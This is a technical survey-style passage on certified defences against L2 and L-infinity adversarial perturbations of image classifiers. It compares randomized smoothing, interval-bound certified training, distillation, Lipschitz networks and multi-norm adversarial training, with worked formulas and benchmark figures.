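A designer could also put unequal noise on the picture without looking at it first. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) presents a framework of this kind, called UCAN, for general norms. The effect on the L-infinity radius is easy to work out for Gaussian noise. If value i gets noise σᵢ, dividing each value by its own noise turns the problem into ordinary smoothing with noise of 1. With two labels, the radius is then

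r = Φ⁻¹(pA) / √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_d²)

With equal noise on every value, the formula reduces to the one with √d. Extremely large noise on nine tenths of the values would act as a fixed mask, removing their terms from the sum and increasing the radius by a factor of √10. Uneven noise should therefore help when the same parts of every picture are unimportant, but do little for the CelebA task.

### More looks, but only in L2

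*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, by a group that includes Lyu and Lecuyer, extends the idea from two looks to twenty. The method starts from pure noise, which a diffusion model turns into a picture step by step. Each step nudges the model's current guess slightly towards the picture being classified. Every nudge reveals a little about that picture, and the noise in the step hides part of that information.

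The amount of noise depends on what the model has produced so far, so nobody can fix every μ in advance. The method therefore uses a privacy filter, which keeps a running total of μ² and cuts off access to the image before the total exceeds a preset budget. The rest of the process uses only what the model has already produced, so the guarantee still holds by post-processing. The final certificate is Cohen's L2 radius.

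On 250 ImageNet images at σ = 2.0, the best version certified the correct class at some radius above zero for 32.0% of images, compared with 26.8% for the one-step denoising of Carlini's group. But at σ = 1.0, one-step denoising was slightly ahead, with 62.0% against 61.2%. With so few images, each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The analysis keeps a separate budget for each pixel value and then combines them. If an attacker changes value i by rᵢ, the combined μ is √(r₁² + … + r_d²)/σ. An L-infinity attacker can set every rᵢ to r, which again gives μ = r√d/σ. Without a mask, looking at the input more times does not reduce the √d factor.

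### A second set of votes

With masking, the certificate still depends only on the vote shares. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as the black-box property that lets smoothing work with any classifier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* keeps the network a black box but also takes votes under a second noise distribution. Any worst-case classifier then has to match both sets of votes, which rules out some of the classifiers that limit the usual radius.

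In principle, one extra distribution is enough. If it covered exactly the region where the base classifier gives the predicted label, the two sets of votes would determine the smoothed classifier's true radius, at least with two labels. But nobody knows that region for a real network, so the method uses a ball around the image instead.

Their main theorem needs a condition they call concentration. Gaussian noise on a picture with many values nearly always has a length close to σ√d. Let T be its median length (the paper also allows other quantiles). The condition holds if the base classifier correctly labels every noisy copy whose noise is shorter than T, except on a set of probability zero. Cohen's flat-boundary classifier breaks this condition because its boundary passes close to the picture and cuts off part of the ball of radius T around it.

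If everything in the ball has label A, then A's vote share after an attack is at least the share of noisy copies that still fall inside the ball. In thousands of dimensions, noise is almost always nearly at right angles to the attacker's change. By Pythagoras' theorem, a change of length r adds about r² to the squared distance between a noisy copy and the original picture. With ordinary Gaussian noise, half of the copies are outside the ball before the attack, and the rest are so close to its surface that even a modest change pushes most of them out.

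The team therefore used a generalised Gaussian, which has the same average squared length but much more variable lengths. Its distribution is skewed, so that the median squared length is below the average and clearly more than half of the copies start inside the ball. The slack is proportional to dσ². An attacker needs an r² of the same order to use it up, so the L2 radius grows with √d. For sufficiently large d, the theorem guarantees a radius of at least

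r = 0.02 · σ√d

Dividing by √d gives an L-infinity radius of 0.02σ, which doesn't shrink as images get larger. At σ = 1.0 this is about 5/255, which would exceed the usual radius for ImageNet. This result doesn't contradict the 2020 limits, because they apply to certificates that use only one set of votes.

Sampling, however, cannot show that a classifier meets the condition. The team drew 50,000 copies from the second distribution. Even if all of them get the correct label, up to 0.015% of the ball might still have a wrong one at the team's confidence level. That small fraction could be enough for an attacker. Under ordinary Gaussian noise, only about 0.015% of copies lie more than 3.6σ from the picture in any given direction, and the wrong labels that sampling missed might all be there. A change of length 3.6σ in that direction would move the centre of the noise to the edge of that region.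 The team's simulations confirm that sampling error quickly suppresses the growth with √d.

The remaining gain is a moderate improvement in the L2 radius, which carries over to L-infinity after division by √d. On ImageNet, with simple noise training, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 2.0 (1.3/255 in L-infinity) rose from 13.7% to 18.7%. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.75 (8/255 in L-infinity) rose from 17.0% to 18.7%.

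Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments and came within 1.7 points of the published CIFAR-10 figures. They lacked the computing power for ImageNet, so they could not check how the method behaves on larger images, which is what the theorem is about. Some of their runs took more than 60 hours. They also found that the average radius hardly grew when they used more than 10,000 samples, although they had expected more growth based on the theory.

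A more serious problem in their other experiments is that double sampling needs generalised Gaussian noise, which produces weaker networks. Gupta and colleagues trained nine CIFAR-10 networks in different ways, with each kind of noise. In all nine cases, ordinary noise with the usual certificate gave an average L2 radius 8% to 12% larger than generalised noise with double sampling. Applying double sampling to ordinary noise made the radius slightly smaller, presumably because the method splits the samples between two estimates. The original team had already conceded that ordinary noise with strong training does as well or slightly better, but hoped that training designed for double sampling would change this.

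Designers can also use the network's slope, but this adds very little for a typical smoothed network, as Delattre and colleagues found in L2.

### Working in fewer dimensions

If the trouble comes from d, one response is to make d smaller. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this by splitting an image into two smaller ones. One diagonal of each two-by-two block of pixels goes to the first sub-image, and the other diagonal goes to the second. Each sub-image gets its own noise and its own network, and the method adds the two vote shares for each label. Sun and colleagues later used the name "dual randomized smoothing" for a different method.

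Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the top label in the two votes. To change the result, an attacker has to make changes whose L2 lengths in the two halves add up to at least

s = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Dividing the effort equally minimises the total L2 length, at s/√2. If both shares equal p, the certified radius is √2 · σΦ⁻¹(p), 41% larger than ordinary smoothing gives for the same share.

The same inequality gives an L-infinity radius. A change of r in every value has length r√(d/2) in each half, so the two lengths add up to r√(2d). The label is safe if this sum is below s, which gives a radius of s/√(2d), the L2 radius divided by √d. Dual smoothing therefore helps by up to the same 41% in L-infinity, but for a given vote the radius still shrinks as 1/√d.

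Even the 41% gain has a drawback, because each network receives half as many pixels and so has fewer neighbours to average when filtering out the noise. If the two halves carried identical information, this would increase the effective noise by 41% and could cancel the gain. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether there is a benefit. At an L2 radius of 0.5 with simple noise training, Xia and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet.

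They report larger gains with a diffusion model, but those figures are not strictly certificates, because the proof requires each network to receive only its own half. The diffusion version joins the noisy halves for denoising, so a change in one half can affect both votes. They argue that an attack on the classifier has little influence on the denoiser, which is plausible but unproven.

Projection goes further and discards most dimensions altogether. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, keep only a picture's principal components, the patterns along which training pictures vary most. The method describes a picture by how much of each pattern it contains, adds noise to those numbers, and rebuilds a picture for the network to classify. If U is the matrix whose columns are the patterns, the certificate covers every change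 v with

‖Uᵀv‖₂ ≤ R

An attacker gains nothing by changing the picture in the discarded directions, however large the change. This removes a weakness of ordinary classifiers, which Pfrommer and colleagues found are vulnerable to changes in those directions.

Projection does not necessarily enlarge the L-infinity radius. The strongest pattern in a collection of photographs is usually close to overall brightness. If the method keeps that pattern, an attacker can brighten every value by r. This change has L2 length r√d both before and after projection, so the L-infinity radius is still R/√d. R doesn't grow either, because adding noise after the projection gives the same votes as adding it to the whole picture and then projecting, and any base classifier could already include that projection.

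Pfrommer's team judge their method by the volume of the certified region and report gains of many orders of magnitude. Volume is a poor guide here because, on CIFAR-10, extending a region by 10% in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10¹²⁷.

Shrinking an image by averaging blocks of pixels helps in L-infinity because it lowers d, and a change of at most r in every pixel is still at most r after averaging. As with the repeated information in larger images, this works only if the task doesn't need the full resolution.

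Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, reviewed this literature and found many theoretical studies of the dimension problem but few practical solutions. In terms of computation, they prefer projection, which can reduce it, to double sampling, which adds to it.

### Why discarding noisy copies can break the proof

L-infinity certificates need a lot of noise, which leaves many of the noisy copies too damaged to recognise. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding those copies and counting only the votes from the rest can invalidate the certificate. This differs from masking, which discards parts of the picture and uses composition to account for the step that chose them.

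Suppose a filter keeps 10% of the noisy copies, and 90% of those get label A. The reported vote share is 90%, but only 9% of all copies both pass the filter and get label A. Cohen's proof limits how fast this 9% can change when an attacker perturbs the image. It does not limit how fast the 90% can change, because the share of copies that pass the filter also changes.

Their simplest counterexample has an input of one number and noise with σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy value only if it is below −1 or above 1, where the classifier is at least 90% confident. Values below −1 get label 0 and values above 1 get label 1. At an input of −0.1, the two labels have these shares:

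| | Label 0 | Label 1 | Radius from Cohen's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the copies that pass | 57.6% | 42.4% | 0.191 |
| Share of all copies | 18.4% | 13.6% | 0.100 |

By symmetry, the label changes at an input of 0, which is 0.1 away, so the first radius is wrong and the second is exact.

As the example also shows, the designer can repair the certificate by counting rejected copies in the total and using the resulting shares in Cohen's formula. This takes no extra runs of the network. The filtered classifier can stay as it is, because dividing both shares by the same number does not change which label wins.

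Khilji and his co-authors found the mistake in the released image code of AuditVotes, a published defence whose filter drops copies with a confidence of 0.9 or less. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, the faulty calculation certified 60.07% of pictures. The corrected calculation certified 32.02%, less than the 39.17% certified by the same network without a filter. They also attacked 128 pictures and, for 12 of them, found a perturbation within the supposedly certified radius that changed the label.

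Some filters allow a better certificate. If the copies that pass form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the ordinary formula is valid for the filtered shares. For other regions, a designer can sometimes prove that the copies that pass are never more spread out than the original noise. The Rényi bound of Li and colleagues then applies directly to the filtered shares. With a filter of this kind, Khilji and colleagues certified 892 of 2,000 pictures similar to CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.2, compared with 725 when they counted rejected copies. They certified the most, 948, without a filter.

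### What would settle the question

The results so far suggest that a privacy-style guarantee can work for L-infinity to a limited extent. Privacy theory gives a sound L-infinity certificate, and masking makes it considerably more useful when the label is determined by a small part of the image whose position can vary. The guarantee is still weak on ordinary photographs at the usual radii.

This approach is still far from working well on ImageNet. An L-infinity radius of 4/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of about 6.1. With σ = 1.0, Cohen's formula certifies that radius only if more than ten billion noisy copies all get the same label. With σ = 2.0, a vote share of 99.9% is enough, but *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* certified only 32.0% of pictures at that noise level, even at radius zero, and the share at 4/255 must be lower. A mask could reduce the noise on the important pixels,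 but the first noisy picture, used to compute the mask, would need noise of about 2.8, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

A convincing positive result would certify a large share of unmodified ImageNet pictures at 4/255 with a practical number of samples. It should also hold at higher resolutions of the same pictures with the L-infinity radius fixed. Lyu's experiment with added backgrounds did not test this, because it kept σ fixed and let the radius shrink. The most promising untested step is to combine existing techniques. Lyu and colleagues suggest adding adversarial training, diffusion denoising or double sampling to their method. A denoiser might help the mask network most, since that network receives the noisiest input.

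A convincing negative result would need a stronger theorem, because even the most general existing limit does not rule out methods that discard fine detail. A proof that assumed only high accuracy on natural photographs would cover masks and downsampling too. For double sampling, it would be enough to prove that the number of samples needed to check the concentration condition grows exponentially with d.

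## Which kind of defence leads under L-infinity attacks today?

Adversarial training leads at the usual L-infinity radii, and by a wider margin than in L2. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best adversarially trained networks keep about 74% accuracy under attack, while the best certified accuracies are around 40%. At 2/255 the two kinds of defence are much closer. The strongest certificates at 8/255 come from networks designed or trained to be easy to prove robust, and smoothing competes only at small radii.

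### Pushing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range of possible values for every unit in a network. If an attacker may change each pixel value by at most r, each pixel value lies in a known interval, and together these intervals form a box. The box contains exactly the images that the L-infinity limit allows, so IBP starts with no approximation error.

If r = 0.1, a pixel value x₁ = 0.5 can range over [0.4, 0.6], and a pixel value x₂ = 0.2 can range over [0.1, 0.3]. A unit that computes x₁ − x₂ then has the interval [0.4 − 0.3, 0.6 − 0.1] = [0.1, 0.5]. A ReLU would leave this interval unchanged because it contains no negative values.

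For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, it is easier to track the centre and half-width of each interval, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* does for the first layer:

new centre = W · centre + b

new half-width = |W| · half-width

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. In the example, the centre is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the half-width is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which again gives [0.1, 0.5].

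IBP's bounds can become loose in the next layer. Suppose two units both compute x₁ − x₂, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. IBP keeps only the interval [0.1, 0.5] for each unit and does not record that both depend on the same pixels, so it allows one unit to be at 0.1 while the other is at 0.5, and returns [−0.4, 0.4]. This interval is valid, since it contains 0, but it is much too wide. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) note in *CTBENCH* that such errors grow exponentially with network depth.

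Wide intervals can prevent a proof even when the network is robust. Suppose h = x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, label A gets the score 2h + 0.05, and label B gets h. A always leads by h + 0.05, which is at least 0.15. But the separate intervals for the scores, [0.25, 1.05] for A and [0.1, 0.5] for B, overlap, so they don't prove that A always leads. Certification programs avoid this problem by merging the subtraction of the two scores into the last layer and bounding the lead directly, which gives [0.15, 0.55]. They have no equally simple remedy for the earlier layers.

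### Mixing bounds with attacks

Certified training is meant to make these intervals narrow. The simplest form uses IBP to compute the smallest possible lead of the correct label over each other label, then trains the network as if those were its actual leads.

The half-width formula shows why this lowers accuracy. Intervals stay narrow only if the weights are small in absolute value or many ReLUs are switched off, and both conditions restrict what the network can learn. Mao and colleagues found fewer active units in networks trained this way.

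Tighter bounds would seem the obvious answer. Some methods keep track of how units depend on each other, so that x₁ − x₂ minus itself comes out as 0. Yet networks trained with them usually do worse than networks trained with plain intervals. Researchers attribute this to the loss, which becomes discontinuous and very sensitive to small changes in the weights. Recent methods therefore keep the loose intervals and weaken their influence by adding attacks:

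- SABR runs PGD, then computes intervals only for a small box around the attacked picture. If the small box has a tenth of the full radius, the half-widths after the first layer are also a tenth as large.
- TAPS uses intervals for the early layers and PGD for the later ones. Intervals overestimate the worst loss and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.
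- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of two losses, (1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss, where α is between 0 and 1.

A mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove robustness, even on the training images. Proof comes after training, from a separate program called a verifier. The verifier first computes tighter bounds than IBP's. If these are inconclusive, it picks a ReLU that could be on or off and treats the two cases separately, since each case allows tighter bounds. It continues splitting until it has proved every case, found an adversarial example or run out of time. This works only for networks trained to need few splits.

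### A fairer comparison of certified training

Mao and colleagues built CTBench because published comparisons between these methods were unreliable. Researchers often copied scores from older papers that had used different verifiers and time limits, and they seldom tuned the older methods well. CTBench trains every method on the same seven-layer convolutional network, tunes each systematically and certifies them all with the same verifier. It also corrects errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, and strengthens the penalty on large weights until training and validation accuracy roughly match.

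The benchmark includes two adversarial training methods for reference: ordinary PGD training and EDAC, a later refinement. These are its results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.7% | about 0% | 72.4% | 78.7% | about 0% | 35.9% |
| EDAC | 89.2% | about 0% | 72.4% | 79.0% | about 0% | 42.5% |
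| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 65.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| STAPS | 77.1% | 64.2% | 66.1% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 35.5% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% |

The zeros come from only ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. De Palma later tested similar networks on 500 images and could certify almost none.

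Much of the newer methods' apparent progress over plain IBP disappeared under fair tuning. At 8/255, the published figures put MTL-IBP half a point ahead of IBP in certified accuracy. In CTBench the difference is 0.1 points, which is smaller than the variation De Palma found between repeated runs of comparable methods. The newer methods mainly improve clean accuracy at that radius, by up to 6 points. At 2/255 they do improve certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP is more than 8 points ahead of IBP.

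The table also shows that the true robust accuracy of the MTL-IBP network at 8/255 lies between 35.4% and 36.0%, a gap of 0.6 points, compared with nearly 17 points for SmoothAdv in L2. A better verifier could therefore hardly improve certified training's score at 8/255. The score is low because of the networks themselves. Those trained for this radius misclassify nearly half of all images even without an attack.

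### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

The best recent results for this kind of training come from distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist uses an adversarially trained teacher with the same seven-layer design as the student. It compares the lists of features that the two networks compute from a picture just before their last layer. For the student, it blends the features of an attacked picture with the IBP intervals around them. It then penalises the distance from the teacher's features for the clean picture to the farther end of each blended interval. This trains the student to keep its features close to the teacher's even when an attacker changes the picture.

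At 2/255, the teacher raised certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 54.1% to 55.2%, but certified accuracy stayed at about 35%. The certified accuracy at 2/255 is the same as MTL-IBP's in CTBench, so the improvement is mostly in clean accuracy.

De Palma's comparison of students with their teachers is especially useful because the networks are the same size and AutoAttack tested them all:

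| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified (500 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Student, 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |

At 2/255, choosing the student lowers accuracy under attack by about 3 points and clean accuracy by 7, but provides a proof of robustness for most images. That trade may be worthwhile in a safety-critical system. At 8/255, accuracy under attack falls by about 5 points, but clean accuracy falls by 23.

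Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher in a simpler way. Their method, AD-CERT, compares the networks' final probabilities and keeps the teacher out of the interval calculation:

loss = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x + v) + α · IBP loss

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ, and v is an attack on the student. The gradient of this term for each label is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives a clean picture 70% for "cat" and 20% for "dog", training pushes the student towards those values on the attacked picture, whereas ordinary adversarial training pushes it towards 100% for "cat".

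AD-CERT set new highs for certified accuracy on several benchmarks for ReLU networks. Melis and colleagues found that, under the same training conditions, distillation that compares probabilities gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than distillation that compares features.

### Networks built from L-infinity distances

Another way to get certificates is to replace the usual units altogether. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which can grow by a large amount if every input moves slightly in the wrong direction. A unit in an L-infinity distance network instead computes

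‖x − w‖∞ + b

which is the largest gap between any input and the matching stored value in w, plus a constant. If no input moves by more than r, no gap can change by more than r, so neither can the output. The same holds in the next layer, whose inputs have all moved by at most r. However deep the network is, no final score can move by more than r.

L-infinity Lipschitz networks are like those designed for L2, except that they limit the effect of a change measured in L-infinity. An attack of radius r can at worst lower the top score by r and raise the runner-up's by r, so the label is safe if the lead exceeds 2r. A lead of 0.063 therefore certifies a radius of 8/255. The certificate takes a single run of the network to compute, holds with certainty, and avoids the factor of √d lost when converting an L2 certificate to L-infinity.

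They are harder to train because each unit's output, and therefore its gradient, depends on just one input at a time. SortNet eases this by sorting the inputs by size and combining them with fixed limits on the weights. De Palma calls it the best design of this kind. It certifies about 40% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, roughly 5 percentage points more than the ReLU networks above, with similar clean accuracy. ReLU networks do better at smaller radii. De Palma suspects that they have a fundamental limitation at 8/255, and proposes applying distillation to Lipschitz networks next.

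### Where smoothing stands

To certify an L-infinity radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a smoothed classifier needs an L2 radius of 0.435. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used this conversion in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* to certify 68.2% of images at 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. Both figures are higher than those of CC-Dist, which came seven years later.

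The comparison is uneven, however, because some of Salman's networks learned from extra images, either through pre-training on ImageNet or from a large unlabelled set. Blum and colleagues found that the best published model trained without extra images had 60.8% certified accuracy and 82.1% clean accuracy. They then combined smoothing with TRADES and reached 62.6% certified accuracy, with 78.8% clean accuracy.

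| Defence on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Certified | Clean | Extra training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, best model | 68.2% | 86.2% | yes |
| De Palma, CC-Dist | 64.4% | 81.6% | no |
| Blum and colleagues | 62.6% | 78.8% | no |
| Salman and colleagues, without extra pictures | 60.8% | 82.1% | no |

With equal training data, certified training is therefore slightly ahead, and its proofs have no sampling error. Smoothing is also close to its limit here. Blum and colleagues used noise of 0.12, at which Cohen's formula requires a vote share of 99.986% for a radius of 0.435. A sample of 100,000 noisy copies can confirm that share only if at most three get a different label.

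At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, smoothing falls well behind. It has to certify an L2 radius of 1.74 to cover attacks of that size, and the highest certified accuracy that Salman and colleagues list at 1.75 is 25%, compared with about 35% for certified training and 40% for SortNet at 8/255.

Lipschitz networks designed for L2 have the same problem. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes BRONet-L, which certifies 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 108/255, enough to cover L-infinity changes of just under 2/255. Under L-infinity attacks of 2/255, it kept 68.8% accuracy, more than the published SABR network's 65.8%. At 8/255, it kept only 21.0%, compared with 35.7% for SABR.

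Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report much higher certified accuracies for smoothing, with far less computation. To estimate how noise would spread the scores, their method runs the network once on the clean picture and treats the network as linear nearby. It then replaces the noisy predictions with a simpler Dirichlet distribution, draws votes from it and puts the largest share of votes into a certificate formula. For L-infinity, they plot curves without listing scores, and call the radii inherently small.

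Their results are not reliable certificates in either norm. Cohen's theorem applies to the network's real votes, but the confidence limit covers only votes drawn from the Dirichlet and doesn't account for the difference between the two. That difference appears to be very large. With σ = 0.5 and a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary sampling certified 8.4% of images at radius zero and 0.8% at an L2 radius of 0.5. For the same kind of network, the reported figures for the new method are 85.4% and 81.1%.

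### The lead of the best adversarially trained networks

The networks at the top of RobustBench are much stronger than De Palma's teachers. By 2024, the leading CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of about 94% and kept about 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Even the modest L-infinity-trained network that Scionis and colleagues tested kept 57.6%, more than the clean accuracy of CC-Dist at that radius.

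Most of this gap comes from the leaders' much larger networks, many millions of generated training images and better training recipes. The training method directly explains less of it, since the teacher and student, which were equal in size and trained on equal data, differed by only 5 points under attack. Looseness in the proofs cannot explain the gap, because AutoAttack brings the certified networks' accuracy down to about 36%.

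Certified training has so far been unable to use depth in the same way, because interval errors accumulate from layer to layer. Some researchers therefore make these networks wider instead of deeper.

The difference is even larger on ImageNet. The leading adversarially trained networks on RobustBench keep about 60% accuracy at 4/255, with about 79% clean accuracy. De Palma's CC-Dist, a certified defence, certifies 14.1% of ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels at a radius of only 1/255, with 28.6% clean accuracy. On full-size pictures, adaptive smoothing certifies 23.1% at 1.28/255. No certified defence comes close to a useful score at 4/255.

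Neither kind of defence has as clear an advantage in training compute. CC-Dist and AD-CERT both need a trained teacher, and they attack every batch and compute intervals during training. De Palma's training runs on a single GPU took about five hours for CIFAR-10 and four days for the small ImageNet images. The record-setting adversarially trained networks need far more computation because they are larger and use more data, not because their training method is inherently slower.

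Certification takes separate computing time. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image, and verifying a test set took from under eight hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to about twelve days for the small ImageNet images. De Palma acknowledges that such verifiers are too slow to check each image in a real-time system. An L-infinity distance network does not have this drawback.

### Using certified training without the certificate

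Certified training may also help designers who want robustness to known attacks but do not need a proof. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) tested whether certified training could prevent catastrophic overfitting, the collapse that makes single-step adversarial training unreliable.

We have good reason to expect this, because a single-step attack relies on the loss changing almost linearly across the permitted box. Catastrophic overfitting occurs when the network bends so sharply inside the box that the single step misses the pictures that fool it. Narrow intervals leave less room for such bends. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found that networks trained with more attack steps already had a lower IBP loss, although they weren't trained to reduce it. With five- or ten-step PGD, the IBP loss fell as the training radius increased.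 It rose with N-FGSM, a single-step method that starts from a very noisy picture and is prone to collapse at larger radii.

They therefore combined single-step attacks with a loss called Exp-IBP, which multiplies the two parts instead of adding them:

loss = (attack loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α

With α tuned for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy, Exp-IBP prevented the collapse in the usual settings for studying single-step training. In some of those settings it also matched or beat five-step PGD, and the resulting networks were largely verifiable.

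Certified training did not replace multi-step training in general, and it matched five-step PGD only in a limited subset of settings. It compared better when networks were shallow and training was long, and under those conditions even pure IBP beat ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at large radii. In CTBench, IBP came within half a point of PGD's accuracy under attack at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was 30 points lower.

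Computing intervals also uses up some of the time that a single-step attack saves. De Palma and colleagues designed a penalty that takes less computation, ForwAbs, which approximates the effect of the IBP loss and needs one extra run of the network. It too prevented the collapse and made single-step training more robust, with much less overhead than Exp-IBP. However, De Palma's group found certified training least competitive on deep networks, the kind that lead RobustBench.

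## Can one model resist both L2 and L-infinity attacks?

One model can resist both, with some loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained on several kinds of attack classified at least 44.0% of pictures correctly when the attacker could choose between an L2 change of 0.5 and an L-infinity change of 8/255. The same design reached 48.1% when researchers trained and tested it on L-infinity attacks alone. Researchers call the share of pictures that stay correct under every attack considered the union accuracy. Proofs that cover both norms are less developed. Most of this research also includes the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which is the hardest to combine with L-infinity.

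### A case where the norms conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that some tasks force a choice between norms. Their task has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of input value:

- One strong feature, which equals y with some fixed probability of at least one half and −y otherwise.
- d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is a constant divided by √d.

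A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sum of all of them can be very reliable. Suppose d is 3,072, η is 4/√d, or about 0.072, and the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 95% accurate under L-infinity changes of 0.144, because they cannot turn 1 into −1. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can always flip that feature, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0%. A classifier that adds up the weak features is still 97.7% accurate under the same L2 attacks. But an L-infinity attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.144, which moves each mean from yη to −yη and makes the classifier almost always wrong.

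Every classifier faces a trade-off between the two attacks. After the L-infinity attack, an example of class +1 has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. An example of class −1 looks the same after an attacker flips its strong feature. Because the two kinds of attacked example have identical distributions but different correct answers, improving accuracy on one reduces accuracy on the other.

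To make this exact, let p₊₋ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature comes from class +1 and the weak ones from class −1. Let p₋₊ be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. Then

accuracy under the L-infinity attack = ½ · (1 + p₊₋ − p₋₊)

accuracy under the strong-feature attack = ½ · (1 + p₋₊ − p₊₋)

These add up to 1, so their average is one half, and the union accuracy cannot be higher than that. A classifier that always predicts +1 does equally well. Tramèr and Boneh stated the theorem for L-infinity and L1, but the proof also covers L2, because flipping the strong feature changes a single value by 2, and that change has the same size in L1 and L2.

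The proof requires radii large enough to reverse each group of features completely. With smaller radii, the two kinds of attacked example no longer look the same, and the theorem does not apply. Tramèr and Boneh describe other settings of the same task in which a nonlinear classifier can resist both L1 and L-infinity attacks. They also caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data. The radii usually used for images leave a picture's true label unchanged, so a classifier as good as a person should be able to resist both attacks on photographs.

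### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

The obvious remedy is to use several attacks in training. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions, each of which runs a separate attack for every norm on every training picture:

- "Max" trains on whichever attacked picture has the highest loss.
- "Avg" trains on all the attacked pictures and averages their losses.

The Max strategy trains the model directly against an attacker who picks the most effective norm for each image, while Avg trains it on all the computed attacks. With three norms, both take nearly three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

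One experiment on CIFAR-10 used L-infinity attacks of size 4/255 and L1 attacks of size 2000/255, or about 7.8. A network trained on L-infinity attacks kept 71.0% accuracy against them but only 16.4% against L1 attacks. A network trained on L1 attacks kept 66.2% against L1 and 53.4% against L-infinity. A single network that matched the better score in each norm would have a union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under both attacks) of at most 66.2%, the lower of those two scores. Training on both attacks reached 61.1% with Max and 59.4% with Avg, about 5 to 7 points below that limit.

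The results on MNIST, usually the easier dataset, were much worse. With radii of 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, the specialists had accuracies of 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% against attacks in their own norms. Union accuracy was 52.4% for Max and 49.9% for Avg.

Gradient masking accounts for part of this failure. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white. Networks trained on L-infinity attacks learn filters that ignore any value below 0.3, so an L-infinity attacker can't raise a black pixel far enough to matter. An L2 attacker can push a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it doesn't help the attacker choose which ones. The network trained only on L-infinity attacks therefore kept 78.1% accuracy under L2 attacks with PGD, but only 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients. The networks trained with Max and Avg also learned to ignore low values,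 and training never exposed this weakness because the training attacks followed gradients.

### Choosing the norm at every step

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that separate attacks are too short-sighted. A separate attack commits to one norm at the start, whereas their multi steepest descent (MSD) can switch norms along the way:

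1. Start with no change to the picture.
2. Compute the gradient, and from it the best step for each norm.
3. Take each of these steps from the current point, and project each result back into the permitted region for its own norm.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and discard the others.
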